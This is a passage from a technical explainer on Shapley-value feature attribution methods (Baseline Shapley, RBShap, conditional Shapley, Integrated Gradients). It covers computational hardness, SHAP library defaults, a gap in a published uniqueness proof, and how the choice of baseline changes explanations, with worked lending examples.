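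Deep trees remain a problem because the number of patterns grows exponentially with depth. In *WOODELF-HD*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) reduced the largest part of the computation from a multiple of 3^D to a multiple of 2^D, where D is the depth. With 50 GB of memory, their program handles trees of depth 21, while its predecessor ran out of memory beyond depth 15.

### Where exact computation is hard

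Marzouk and colleagues studied which of these calculations have polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. BShap and RBShap both have such algorithms for linear regression, single decision trees, and ensembles that add or average the outputs of their trees. Conditional Shapley is NP-hard for the same models when the distribution is a finite table of data. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible. If the features are independent, conditional Shapley equals RBShap, so it also has a polynomial-time algorithm for these models.

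Conditional Shapley is hard to compute even for a linear model. Finding the matching rows for one set of features is easy, but the calculation has to combine exponentially many sets. With BShap, v(S) for a linear model is a constant plus a separate term for each feature in S, so the Shapley formula simplifies. Empirical conditional Shapley doesn't simplify this way because it divides by the number of rows that match on S, which depends on the whole set. Sundararajan and Najmi's matching algorithm is fast only if the user samples feature orders instead of going through them all.

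Computing BShap itself is NP-hard for tree ensembles that decide by majority vote. Marzouk and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of values to yes-or-no variables meets all m conditions in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables.

1. Build one tree for each condition. The tree votes 1 if its condition holds and an extra feature, z, is also 1.
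2. Add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. The ensemble now has 2m − 1 trees and returns 1 only if all m conditions hold and z = 1.
3. Let the explicand be all ones and the baseline all zeros. The hybrid inputs then include every possible assignment.
4. Adding z changes the output from 0 to 1 for assignments that meet all the conditions and has no effect for the rest. Its attribution is positive if and only if such an assignment exists.

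A fast way to compute BShap exactly would therefore solve 3-SAT. This difficulty comes from the vote, because if the ensemble averaged its trees' outputs instead, linearity would let us explain each tree separately. Marzouk and colleagues also prove that BShap is hard to compute for neural networks with sigmoid activations and for a type of recurrent network. RBShap is at least as hard in these cases, because BShap is RBShap with a single background row.

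These results are about computing exact answers in the worst case, and an approximation may be good enough. If there are 30 variables and only one assignment satisfies the formula, with 15 of the variables set to 1, the attribution to z is about one in 4.8 billion. Sampling would almost certainly return zero, which wrongly implies that the formula can't be satisfied but is a negligible error in an explanation. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values, using RBShap's set function, for users who need a guarantee.

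### What the SHAP library computes by default

In SHAP, the number of background rows the user supplies usually determines whether the method is BShap or RBShap. The library's main interface, Explainer, takes a table of background data, replaces absent features with values from its rows, runs the model and averages the outputs. One row gives BShap with that row as the baseline, and several rows give RBShap. In the example f = ab + c, the attributions are (3, 3, 1, 0) with the baseline (0,0,0,0) and (0, 6, 1, 0) with the baseline (2,0,0,0). A background table with both rows gives their average, (1.5, 4.5, 1, 0).

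| SHAP tool | What the user supplies | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer or KernelExplainer | one background row | BShap |
| Explainer or KernelExplainer | several background rows | RBShap |
| LinearExplainer | a table of background data | RBShap |
| TreeExplainer | several background rows | RBShap |
| TreeExplainer | no background data | path-dependent TreeSHAP |

For tabular data, the standard way of replacing absent features has the name "Independent", but it doesn't shuffle the columns separately.

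It produces one hybrid input per background row, so the absent features take a combination of values found in a real record. By default it uses at most 100 rows, sampling at random from any larger table. A user who supplies 10,000 applicants therefore gets RBShap over 100 of them.

Since version 0.47, SHAP's KernelExplainer has also limited its regression to the top ten features by default. This can mislead users, because in a model with 30 features, a zero may mean only that a feature was not in the top ten.

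Conditional attributions require a deliberate choice. For linear models, SHAP offers a tool called Impute, which takes correlations between features into account.

By default, SHAP's TreeExplainer computes RBShap if the user supplies background data, for which the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows. Otherwise, it uses path-dependent TreeSHAP, which matches neither BShap nor RBShap. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes path-dependent TreeSHAP as the most widely used approach because it is efficient. Two analysts with the same model and the same applicant can therefore get different attributions if only one of them supplies background data.

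## What does the uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley prove?

Sundararajan and Najmi defend BShap with a uniqueness theorem, which states that for any given baseline, only BShap satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, demand monotonicity and affine scale invariance (a condition on units of measurement). The theorem starts from the model itself rather than from a set function v, as Shapley's 1953 theorem does. The proof relies on a result from the economics of cost sharing, but there is a gap in the step that applies this result to models. The printed theorem also leaves out an axiom it needs.

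### Why Shapley's axioms allow many methods

In Shapley's games a player is either present or absent, so a game with two players has only four values. A model with two continuous features also has outputs for the feature values in between. For f = a²b, with baseline (0,0) and explicand (1,1), the outputs for the four hybrid inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so BShap gives each feature 0.5. The model f = ab has the same four outputs and gets the same attributions, although a²b multiplies by a twice.

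Other methods also use the outputs at feature values between the baseline and the input. Suppose we split each feature's change into m equal steps, put all 2m steps in a random order, and credit each feature with the changes in output at its own steps. For a²b, the average credit for a over all orders is (4m − 1)/(6m).

| Steps per feature | Credit for a | Credit for b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (BShap) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
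| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| no limit (Integrated Gradients) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

As m grows, the random paths from baseline to explicand concentrate around the straight line between them. Sundararajan and Najmi use this construction to connect BShap to Integrated Gradients (IG), which is computed along that line.

Every row of the table satisfies efficiency, dummy, linearity and symmetry. Efficiency holds because the changes add up to f(x) − f(x') in any order, and dummy holds because changing an unused feature doesn't change the output. There is one method for each m, and any weighted average of these methods also satisfies the four axioms, so infinitely many methods satisfy them.

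### Units and zero points

Affine scale invariance requires that attributions stay the same when someone changes a feature's units or zero point and adjusts the model to match. If a model takes temperature in Celsius, rewriting it for Fahrenheit and converting the explicand and baseline must not change the credit for temperature. Let T be the conversion that replaces xᵢ with cxᵢ + d, where c is not zero. Then the axiom is

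A(x, x', f) = A(T(x), T(x'), f∘T⁻¹)

where A is the attribution method and f∘T⁻¹ is the model that converts its input back before using it. Sundararajan and Najmi's printed formula has the two models the wrong way round, but their temperature example makes the meaning clear.

The case for this axiom is strong because units are usually a matter of convention. For example, one analyst may record a basketball player's shooting accuracy as a percentage and another as a fraction (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011, *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*).

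The axiom also rules out dividing f(x) and f(x') separately among the features, starting from zero each time, and subtracting the results. Suppose f = ab, the baseline is (1,1) and the explicand is (2,1). Dividing the explicand's output of 2 equally gives 1 to each feature, and dividing the baseline's output of 1 gives 0.5 to each. The difference is 0.5 each, so b gets half the credit although its value is the same in both inputs. If we move b's zero point to 1, the same method gives a the whole credit of 1 and b nothing.

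### The theorem from cost sharing

Friedman and Moulin study cost-sharing problems in which the baseline is zero demand, demands are non-negative, and the cost never falls when an agent demands more. The shares must add up to the cost, and no share can be negative.

Friedman and Moulin consider methods that satisfy dummy and additivity (linearity restricted to sums of cost functions). *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) shows that such methods correspond to ways of rationing. Each method can be described as supplying the demands gradually and charging each agent for the increases in cost that occur as that agent's supply rises. The methods differ in when each agent's supply rises.

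| Method | How supply rises | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | one agent at a time, in random order | yes | yes | no |
| Aumann–Shapley | all together, in proportion to demand | yes | no | yes |
| Serial cost sharing | all at the same speed, each stopping when its demand is met | no | yes | no |

With a baseline of zero, BShap is the Shapley–Shubik method and IG is the Aumann–Shapley method. Scale invariance is the part of affine scale invariance that covers changes of units. Proportionality requires each agent to pay in proportion to its demand when the cost depends only on total demand.

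A model with two thresholds shows why the first two conditions together require features to move one at a time. The model returns 1 if a is at least 1 and b is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0,0) and the explicand is (2,3). As the features move from the baseline to the explicand, whichever crosses its threshold last gets all the credit.

- If the features rise in proportion, a reaches 1 halfway along and b reaches 2 two-thirds of the way along, so b gets 1. If the explicand's b is 6 instead, b reaches 2 a third of the way along, and its credit falls to 0. Demand monotonicity fails.
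- If they rise at the same speed, b is last whether its final value is 3 or 6. But if we measure a in units a third of the size, its threshold becomes 3, a comes last, and the credit moves from b to a. Scale invariance fails.
- If they rise one at a time, each feature crosses its threshold during its own move. So b is last in half the orders and gets 0.5, whatever its final value and whatever the units.

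A smooth model that closely follows these steps gives nearly the same results. Friedman and Moulin prove more generally that, among additive methods that satisfy dummy, the random-order methods are exactly those that also satisfy scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Random-order methods average over orders of the agents, possibly with unequal weights. For f = ab and demands of (1,1), a method that gives 80 per cent of the weight to the order with a first charges 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b. Symmetry rules out unequal weights, which leaves Shapley–Shubik.

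Sundararajan and Najmi omit "some technical conditions" from their statement of this theorem. Sun and Sundararajan's version includes one of them, continuity at zero: shares cannot jump as a demand approaches zero. It excludes the methods in *Simple random order methods to share costs* (2003) whose weights change abruptly depending on which agents have positive demands.

### From costs to models

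Unlike the cost in a cost-sharing problem, a model's output can fall as a feature rises, and its baseline need not be zero. Sundararajan and Najmi's reduction theorem covers such models. It states that if a method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, then for any model with bounded derivatives, each feature's attribution is the difference between its shares in two cost-sharing problems.

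For an example, take f = ab with baseline (1,2) and explicand (3,1). The prediction rises from 2 to 3.

1. Shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and the explicand is non-negative. Here a rises, so let u = a − 1. Feature b falls, so let w = 2 − b. The baseline becomes (0,0), the explicand becomes (2,1), and the model becomes g = (1 + u)(2 − w) = 2 + 2u − w − uw. By affine scale invariance, the attributions stay the same.
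2. Write g as the difference of two functions that never decrease. Between the baseline and the explicand, the lowest slope of g in either feature is −3. Let f₂ = 3u + 3w, and let f₁ = g + f₂ = 2 + 5u + 2w − uw. Neither function decreases in this range.
3. Apply linearity. Since g = f₁ − f₂, the attributions for g are those for f₁ minus those for f₂. Both are now cost-sharing problems, so Friedman and Moulin's theorem applies to each.

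The Shapley–Shubik shares of a and b are 9 and 1 for f₁, and 6 and 3 for f₂. Subtracting the f₂ shares from the f₁ shares gives 3 to a and −2 to b. BShap gives the same result directly. a adds 4 if it changes first and 2 if it changes second, which averages to 3, while b subtracts 1 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, which averages to −2.

The first step of the printed proof has a slip. It flips a feature when the explicand's value is negative, but it should do so when that value is below the baseline's. In this example b = 1 is positive, so the printed rule would not flip it, and its shifted value would be −1.

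The condition on derivatives matters more because it means the proof doesn't cover decision trees, although BShap itself works for them. A tree's output jumps at each split, so adding a straight line cannot turn it into a function that never decreases.

### The gap in the proof

The third step assumes that the attributions for f₁ and f₂ are valid cost shares. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that cost shares must be non-negative, and that linearity and affine scale invariance don't guarantee this. Their counterexample is a method for models with one feature:

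A(x, x', F) = F(x') − F(x)

This is the change in the prediction with the wrong sign. It satisfies linearity, because the difference for a sum of models is the sum of the models' differences. It also satisfies affine scale invariance, because changing the units leaves both predictions the same.

For F(y) = y, with baseline 0 and explicand 1, the attribution is 0 − 1 = −1. If the reduction theorem were true, −1 would be the difference between two valid cost shares that this method produces. But the method returns zero or a negative number for any function that never decreases, and a valid share cannot be negative. Both shares would therefore be zero, and their difference would be 0 instead of −1.

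So the reduction theorem is false as stated, and the proof of BShap's uniqueness fails because it depends on that theorem. But the counterexample doesn't show that another method satisfies all the axioms for BShap. It breaks efficiency, because the attribution should be 1. It also breaks demand monotonicity, because raising the explicand from 1 to 2 lowers the attribution from −1 to −2, although F increases.

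Adding efficiency to the reduction theorem would not be enough to rescue it. Against a similar claim about path methods, Lundstrom and colleagues use a method that takes a detour. With baseline (0,0) and explicand (1,1), it goes once around the square, through (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1) and back to (0,0), and then follows the straight line to (1,1). For F = ab², the credits along the way are:

| Part of the route | Credit for a | Credit for b |
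|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) to (0,1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| straight line to (1,1) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| total | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The attributions sum to 1, as efficiency requires, and the method also satisfies linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance. But the attribution to a is negative, even though the function never decreases. Demand monotonicity excludes this method too, because raising a makes that attribution more negative.

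### Repairing the theorem

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the reduction by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. It requires all attributions to be non-negative if the model's output never decreases as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its explicand value. Both f₁ and f₂ meet this condition, so their attributions are non-negative and the third step is valid.

BShap satisfies the new axiom because each feature's attribution is an average of marginal contributions, and none of these contributions is negative in this case. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a study of attributions for financial models, lists the same property, stated for v, among those that BShap preserves.

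In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan wrote that it was "not clear if the uniqueness properties continue to hold" when these results are carried over from cost sharing to attribution, though they suspected that the properties would hold after some modification. Their own uniqueness theorem, for a narrower class of models, includes an axiom much like non-decreasing positivity.

For polynomial models, the axioms for BShap already imply non-decreasing positivity. Suppose that a has the same value in the explicand and the baseline, and move its zero point to that value. Doubling the scale of a then leaves the explicand and the baseline unchanged, since a is zero in both, but it turns a term such as a²b into a²b/4. By affine scale invariance, a gets the same credit for both terms. By linearity, its credit for the second is a quarter of its credit for the first. Its credit must therefore be zero.

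The same argument works for every term that contains a, and the dummy axiom covers the terms that don't. So a feature that hasn't changed gets zero credit. If the model never decreases in a, demand monotonicity then keeps the credit for a from falling below zero as a rises. The gap therefore seems much less serious for BShap than the reduction theorem's failure might suggest, but this argument doesn't cover every model, and adding the axiom is simpler.

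The other repair is to restore efficiency. Sundararajan and Najmi include it when they quote the cost-sharing theorem, but leave it out of their corollary for BShap. Without it, a method that doubles every BShap attribution would satisfy all the listed axioms, as would a method that gives every feature an attribution of zero. Non-decreasing positivity does not rule out either method. The omission is probably an oversight, because elsewhere they describe efficiency as part of the framing of the attribution problem.

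The proof works once we add efficiency, non-decreasing positivity and the technical conditions. The method must then agree with Shapley–Shubik on cost-sharing problems and, by linearity, with BShap on every model that the reduction covers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a full proof along these lines for IG, but not for BShap.

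### How Integrated Gradients differs

IG moves all the features from the baseline to the explicand together and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + t(x − x')) dt

The derivative is the model's slope in feature i at a point on the straight line from the baseline (t = 0) to the explicand (t = 1). IG requires these slopes, so it doesn't work for tree ensembles.

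*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) lists demand monotonicity as the property that distinguishes BShap. For IG, Sundararajan and Najmi replace it with proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the explicand's values if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Their corollary for IG has the same gap and also omits efficiency. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's corrected list is linearity, affine scale invariance, efficiency, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

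For polynomials, we can derive IG from proportionality without using cost sharing at all, so the gap doesn't matter there. Take a²b at (1,1) again and rewrite it as

a²b = [ (2a + b)³ − 2(a + b)³ − 6a³ + b³ ] / 6

In the first term, measuring a in units half the size turns 2a into a single feature with the value 2. By proportionality, a gets two-thirds of 27, which is 18. It gets half of the 16 in the second term, all of the 6 in the third and none of the fourth. Its credit is therefore (18 − 8 − 6)/6 = 2/3, which matches IG. The same method works for any polynomial, because every polynomial can be written as a combination of powers of weighted sums.

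Sundararajan and Najmi compare BShap and IG on two models, with baseline (0,0) and explicand (5,1).

| Model | BShap: a | BShap: b | IG: a | IG: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)³ | 170 | 46 | 180 | 36 |
| min(a, b) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

For (a + b)³, the prediction is 216. Feature a adds 5³ = 125 if it changes first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it changes second, so BShap gives it the average, 170. IG divides the 216 between a and b in the ratio 5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG result a bit more principled here. That seems right if a and b are balances on two credit cards and the model uses only the total debt, because BShap gives a dollar on one card more credit than a dollar on the other, which is odd.

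For min(a, b), the output stays at 0 until both features have changed, so BShap gives each 0.5. On the straight line to (5,1), b is always the smaller value, so only b affects the output and IG assigns b the full attribution.

The February 2020 preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives the BShap attributions for min(a, b) as 2.5 and −1.5. These figures don't follow from the definition of BShap, under which v({a}) and v({b}) are both 0 when the baseline is zero. They would be correct if v(S) were the minimum over only the features in S, with v(∅) = 0, so that v({a}) = 5 and v({b}) = 1. Sundararajan and Najmi interpret the negative figure as b trying to decrease the minimum. But b rises from 0 to 1, and raising b never lowers the minimum, so BShap could not give b a negative attribution.

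IG breaks demand monotonicity on the same model. At (0.5,1), a is the smaller value along the whole path, so IG gives it the full 0.5. If a rises to 5, its IG credit falls to zero, even though raising a never lowers the minimum. Its BShap credit rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Someone comparing two applicants might find the IG result misleading, but someone looking for the feature that currently limits the score might prefer it.

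Affine scale invariance extends proportionality from simple totals to every model that applies a function to a weighted sum of features, including the probability from a logistic regression. If feature i has coefficient βᵢ, its credit must be proportional to βᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). BShap satisfies this for the log odds, which are linear, but generally not for the probability.

According to Sun and Sundararajan, Friedman and Moulin consider proportionality less natural than their other axioms because it restricts only some problems. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend it but concede that it seems, at first glance, to fit cost sharing better than machine learning. Their stronger example for IG is the model a¹⁰⁰b, with a baseline of zero and both features equal to 2. BShap divides the prediction equally between the features, while IG gives 100/101 of it to a. BShap's answer is reasonable for someone asking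 which features had to change for the output to leave zero, since both did. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how strongly the output responds to each feature between the baseline and the input.

### When the choice makes no difference

Sun and Sundararajan prove that BShap and IG agree at every pair of inputs exactly when the model is a sum of terms that are each either a function of one feature or a product in which each feature appears at most once. So the two methods always agree for ab + c and a² + bc, but not for a²b.

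One of Sun and Sundararajan's examples is a company that buys parts abroad. Its spending is the quantity bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. If the quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope of spending at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86. BShap and IG both give about 8.6 to quantity, 62.3 to price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86. Because the two methods agree here, the company doesn't have to choose between demand monotonicity and proportionality to explain the change.

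For other models the choice matters, but the axioms may not settle it for a particular model. Sun and Sundararajan cite Redekop's observation that the Aumann–Shapley method satisfies all the axioms for Shapley–Shubik if the cost function has increasing marginal costs. The model (a + b)³ is an example. With a baseline of zero and non-negative features, IG gives a the credit a(a + b)², which always rises with a. Demand monotonicity is therefore no reason to reject IG's 180 and 36 for this model. The uniqueness theorem excludes IG because IG violates the axiom on other models, such as min(a, b). A bank with only one model to explain may not care how its method behaves on others.

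### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem covers only methods that take a model, an explicand and a baseline and return attributions. Conditional Shapley also needs a distribution, so the theorem shows only that it solves a different problem, not that it is wrong. Yeh and colleagues prove a rival uniqueness theorem from different requirements.

Choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, as Sarpong and Commey note. Symmetry may be inappropriate if an analyst has a reason to put some features before others, such as a known causal order. Without symmetry, the other axioms allow any random-order method. Friedman and Moulin prove that no additive method that satisfies dummy can satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity. If proportionality matters more, the result is IG.

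The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another, because every axiom holds the baseline fixed or changes only its units. For example, min(a, b) is 0 at the baselines (0,0), (5,0) and (0,1). For the prediction at (5,1), BShap gives a and b equal credit with the first baseline, gives all the credit to b with the second, and gives it all to a with the third.

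## How does the choice of baseline change an explanation, and how should one choose?

Changing the baseline can remove a feature's credit, reverse its sign or move credit between other features, even when the model and the explicand stay the same. The uniqueness theorem does not specify which baseline to use.

### The arithmetic of a new baseline

In a linear model, BShap gives feature i the attribution

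φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient. Suppose a lender's risk score is 2 × debt − income, with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with a debt of 8 and an income of 5 scores 11. If the baseline income is 9, income gets a credit of 4, because the applicant earns less than the baseline and this raises the risk. If the baseline income is 5, income gets nothing. If it is 0, income gets −5.

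Replacing x' with another baseline x'' changes the attribution by βᵢ(x'ᵢ − x''ᵢ). This expression doesn't depend on the explicand, so every applicant's income attribution shifts by the same amount and the differences between applicants stay the same. But the ranking of features within one explanation can change. With a baseline debt of 5 and income of 5, this applicant's debt gets an attribution of 6 and income gets 0. With a baseline debt of 8 and income of 9, debt gets 0 and income gets 4.

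If features interact, a feature's credit also depends on the baseline values of the other features. For f = ab,

φₐ = (a − a')(b + b')/2

so the credit for a is the change in a times the average of b's two values. The formula for b is the same with the letters swapped. For the explicand (2,3), whose prediction is 6, four baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Baseline prediction | Credit for a | Credit for b |
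|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (4,1) | 4 | −4 | 6 |

The baselines (0,0) and (0,1) have the same prediction and the same value of a, yet the credit for a rises from 3 to 4. This is because each unit of a adds b to the prediction, and the average of b's baseline and explicand values rises from 1.5 to 2. An analyst who corrects the baseline value of one feature therefore has to recalculate the credit for every feature that interacts with it. With the baseline (4,1), a falls from 4 to 2 on the way to the explicand, so its credit is negative.

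### When zero is an arbitrary number

Many analysts set every baseline value to zero, which can make an explanation depend on how a feature is coded. Chen and colleagues show this in their 2022 survey, using a linear model of height in inches, weight in pounds and gender. The explicand is a man. If men are coded as 0 and women as 1, the model adds 10 for a woman, and the man's gender gets no credit. If the coding is reversed, an equivalent model starts 10 higher and subtracts 10 for a man, so his gender gets −10. A reader could conclude from the first explanation that being male makes no difference and from the second that it lowers the prediction, even though the two models always make the same predictions.

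This is consistent with affine scale invariance, which BShap satisfies, because that axiom requires the baseline to be recoded along with the feature. The recoding replaces g with 1 − g, so a baseline of 0, which stood for a man, should become 1, which still stands for a man. Gender then gets zero credit under both codings. The all-zeros rule instead keeps the baseline at 0, which now stands for a woman, so the choice of coding determines whether the man is compared with a man or a woman. Both attributions are correct, since a man differs from a woman by −10 and from another man by 0.

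Using the mean avoids this problem, because a change of units converts a feature's mean in the same way as its other values. In Chen and colleagues' example, the man's height and weight are average, so each gets an attribution of zero. If half the people in the data are women, his gender gets −5 under either coding. The drawback is that the baseline person is then half male and half female.

A nonlinear change of scale can change the mean baseline. Incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $100,000 have a mean of $50,000, but if the model takes the logarithm of income, averaging the logarithms gives a baseline equivalent to about $39,000. The median is $30,000 either way.

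The meaning of an all-zeros baseline also depends on how the data were prepared. Many analysts standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that an all-zeros baseline is then the average record. If the data are not standardised, the same software setting would compare Chen and colleagues' man with someone of zero height and weight.

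### How much do real explanations change?

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied IG to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get no credit, so the explanation for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. If the baseline is another colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead. BShap also gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline.

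They also tried four baselines that are not a single colour. One is the image that differs most from the original within the allowed pixel range. It has no blind spot, but it is built from the original, so it represents missing information poorly. Another, a blurred copy of the original, gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours. The other two, random pixels and the original with random noise added, can match the original in places by chance, which is a reason to average over several draws.

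In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of baseline on tabular data, using four attribution methods, including KernelSHAP and IG. The five datasets covered phone-style motion sensors, card fraud, crime rates, spam and the COMPAS risk scores, and had between 11 and 561 features. For each combination, they replaced the features given the most credit with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. A steep fall means the explanation had identified features the model needed.

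Values drawn evenly from each feature's range and the record furthest from the explicand both did badly as baselines, often doing little better than a random control, if at all. A constant, a blurred record, the explicand plus noise, and an average based on training data all did better, but none was best everywhere. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the closer they are to the data distribution, since the furthest record may be an outlier. The good result for a constant is weaker support for using zero than it seems, because they had standardised the continuous features, so a constant of zero would have been the mean.

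All the baselines performed equally well on the fraud data, but they may still have given different explanations. The test measures only whether the top features matter to the model, and two very different sets of attributions can pass it. The fraud data are also highly imbalanced, with 99.8 per cent of the records in one class, and Haug and colleagues advise caution about the result.

Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, compared attributions under two baselines for neural networks that imitate physical simulations. In one simulation, fluid seeps through porous material, and the input is a map of the material's permeability in each of 1,024 cells. They calculated reference attributions with 300,000 runs of the model, once with absent cells set to zero and once with absent cells set to the map's mean. The median correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.24.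 In a second simulation, of a substance that diffuses and sticks to a surface, it was −0.02.

A cell with zero permeability blocks the flow, so with a zero baseline most of the credit goes to the cells around the output point that let fluid reach it. With the mean as the baseline, fluid can flow everywhere, so the whole map contributes. Someone who used these explanations to decide where to take measurements would choose different places depending on the baseline.

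Attribution methods can also disagree because they use different baselines. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) compared methods on simulated tabular data and concluded that different baselines were the main cause of disagreement. The data had no interactions or correlated features, which limits the finding. It also makes the finding easy to understand, because BShap and IG agree exactly when each feature acts separately and both methods use the same baseline. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, reached a similar view with a network that forecasts a small chaotic system whose equations are known. They derived separate reference explanations for methods with a built-in baseline and methods that let the user choose one, and found that the two groups measure different things.

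A better baseline may still not make an explanation useful. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) tested whether attributions help with practical tasks, such as finding a change that would alter a prediction. IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, but with either baseline it was often close to random guessing.

### Accurate under every baseline, but not the same

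Some papers report that the baseline makes little difference, but most of these results concern how accurately a method computes attributions once the baseline is fixed. Such accuracy results don't show whether the attributions stay the same when the baseline changes.

In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) developed a fast way to approximate Shapley values for networks that classify molecules. They tested it with three baselines for absent atoms: the molecule's average atom, all zeros and all ones. For each baseline, they computed exact Shapley values for 30 molecules of at most 20 atoms by evaluating every subset of atoms. They then measured the cosine similarity between the exact and approximate values, which is 1 if two lists of attributions are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

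| Baseline | Similarity to exact values | Spread of outputs across sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.997 | 0.20 |
| Zeros | 0.976 | 0.24 |
| Ones | 0.998 | 6.45 |

Heidari and Rabusseau conclude that Shapley values are "robust to the choice of baseline". The experiment shows only that their approximation is robust, because each similarity compares two answers computed with the same baseline. It doesn't compare the explanation computed with zeros to the one computed with ones. The last column suggests that these explanations differ a great deal, since the model's outputs for partly masked molecules vary about 30 times as much with ones as with the mean.

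For the model f = ab at (2,3), a program that computes BShap exactly has a similarity of 1 to the correct answer for every baseline, but its explanations still vary with the baseline. The baselines (0,0) and (1,1) give the explanations (3,3) and (2,3), which have a similarity of 0.98. Another baseline gives (−4,6), which has a similarity of only 0.20 to (3,3).

In OperatorSHAP, Stiller and colleagues write that the baseline has no meaningful influence on faithfulness, their measure of fit, which was 0.950 with zeros and 0.985 with the mean. Their fast method's correlation with the reference attributions changed more, from 0.946 with zeros to 0.855 with the mean. Both correlations are high, which rules out sampling noise as the main cause of the −0.24 correlation between the two baselines' reference attributions. The two baselines therefore give unrelated explanations, even though the method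 computes each one fairly well.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which treats groups of related time series over a stretch of time as single players, gives some evidence of stable attributions. For one test sample in each of four datasets, the experiment changed the background data ten times and compared the explanations. They stayed very similar for the grouped method and varied most for KernelSHAP. Adding up the credit for many cells cancels some of the variation but loses detail. The experiment tested only changes to the background set, and a switch from average patients to healthy ones could have a much larger effect. In a separate test, filling masked values with zeros or noise lowered one performance score by 4.0 and 4.83 per cent respectively, but that score doesn't measure whether the explanations agree.

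Tests that delete features are also an imperfect guide to the best baseline because, as Sarpong and Commey note, the test has to replace the deleted features with something, and its result depends on that replacement. An explanation can score well because its baseline resembles the one in the test. The baseline that scores best may also not give the explanations people find clearest. In the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the all-zeros baseline scored best of all eight formulations in a deletion test, but reviewers found its explanations the least clear. The odds that they called them clear were 43 per cent below the average for all formulations. Using feature means made no significant difference to clarity.

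### One applicant, five comparisons

No test can pick the right baseline for every purpose, so it makes sense to start from the comparison the reader wants. Suppose the lender, whose score is again 2 × debt − income, refuses anyone who scores above 8. Applicants' debts and incomes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10. The refused applicant has a debt of 8 and an income of 5, so their score is 11.

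| Baseline | Debt, income | Baseline score | Credit for debt | Credit for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0, 0 | 0 | 16 | −5 |
| Average applicant | 5, 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Average approved applicant | 3.4, 5.6 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 0.6 |
| A point on the threshold | 6, 4 | 8 | 4 | −1 |
| The applicant's record last year | 8, 9 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

All five rows are correct. Income helps the applicant in two of them, hurts in two and makes no difference in one.

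An all-zeros baseline shows how the score builds up from nothing. This is sensible when zero means absence, as with missed payments or with heat in one of Stiller and colleagues' simulations, but it works poorly for income. With a baseline of zero, the explanation can never show income raising anyone's risk, and income gets no attribution for someone who has none, although that may be the whole reason for the refusal. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which blood sugar would get zero attribution for a patient whose blood sugar is zero, although that level is fatal. Zero is also a bad default for categories. If the numbers 0 to 3 stand for four occupations, a zero baseline compares everyone with whichever occupation is coded 0.

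The average applicant is a good baseline for explaining why a score is unusual. But any feature on which the applicant matches the average gets zero credit, so an applicant with the average income of 5 gets none for income, even though the score depends on it. The median marks the same point after a feature is converted to logarithms, and for a yes-or-no feature it is a value that people actually have. But for such a feature it is the majority's value, so if 60 per cent of applicants own a home, home ownership gets zero credit for all of them and can appear only in the explanations of people who rent.

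### The threshold

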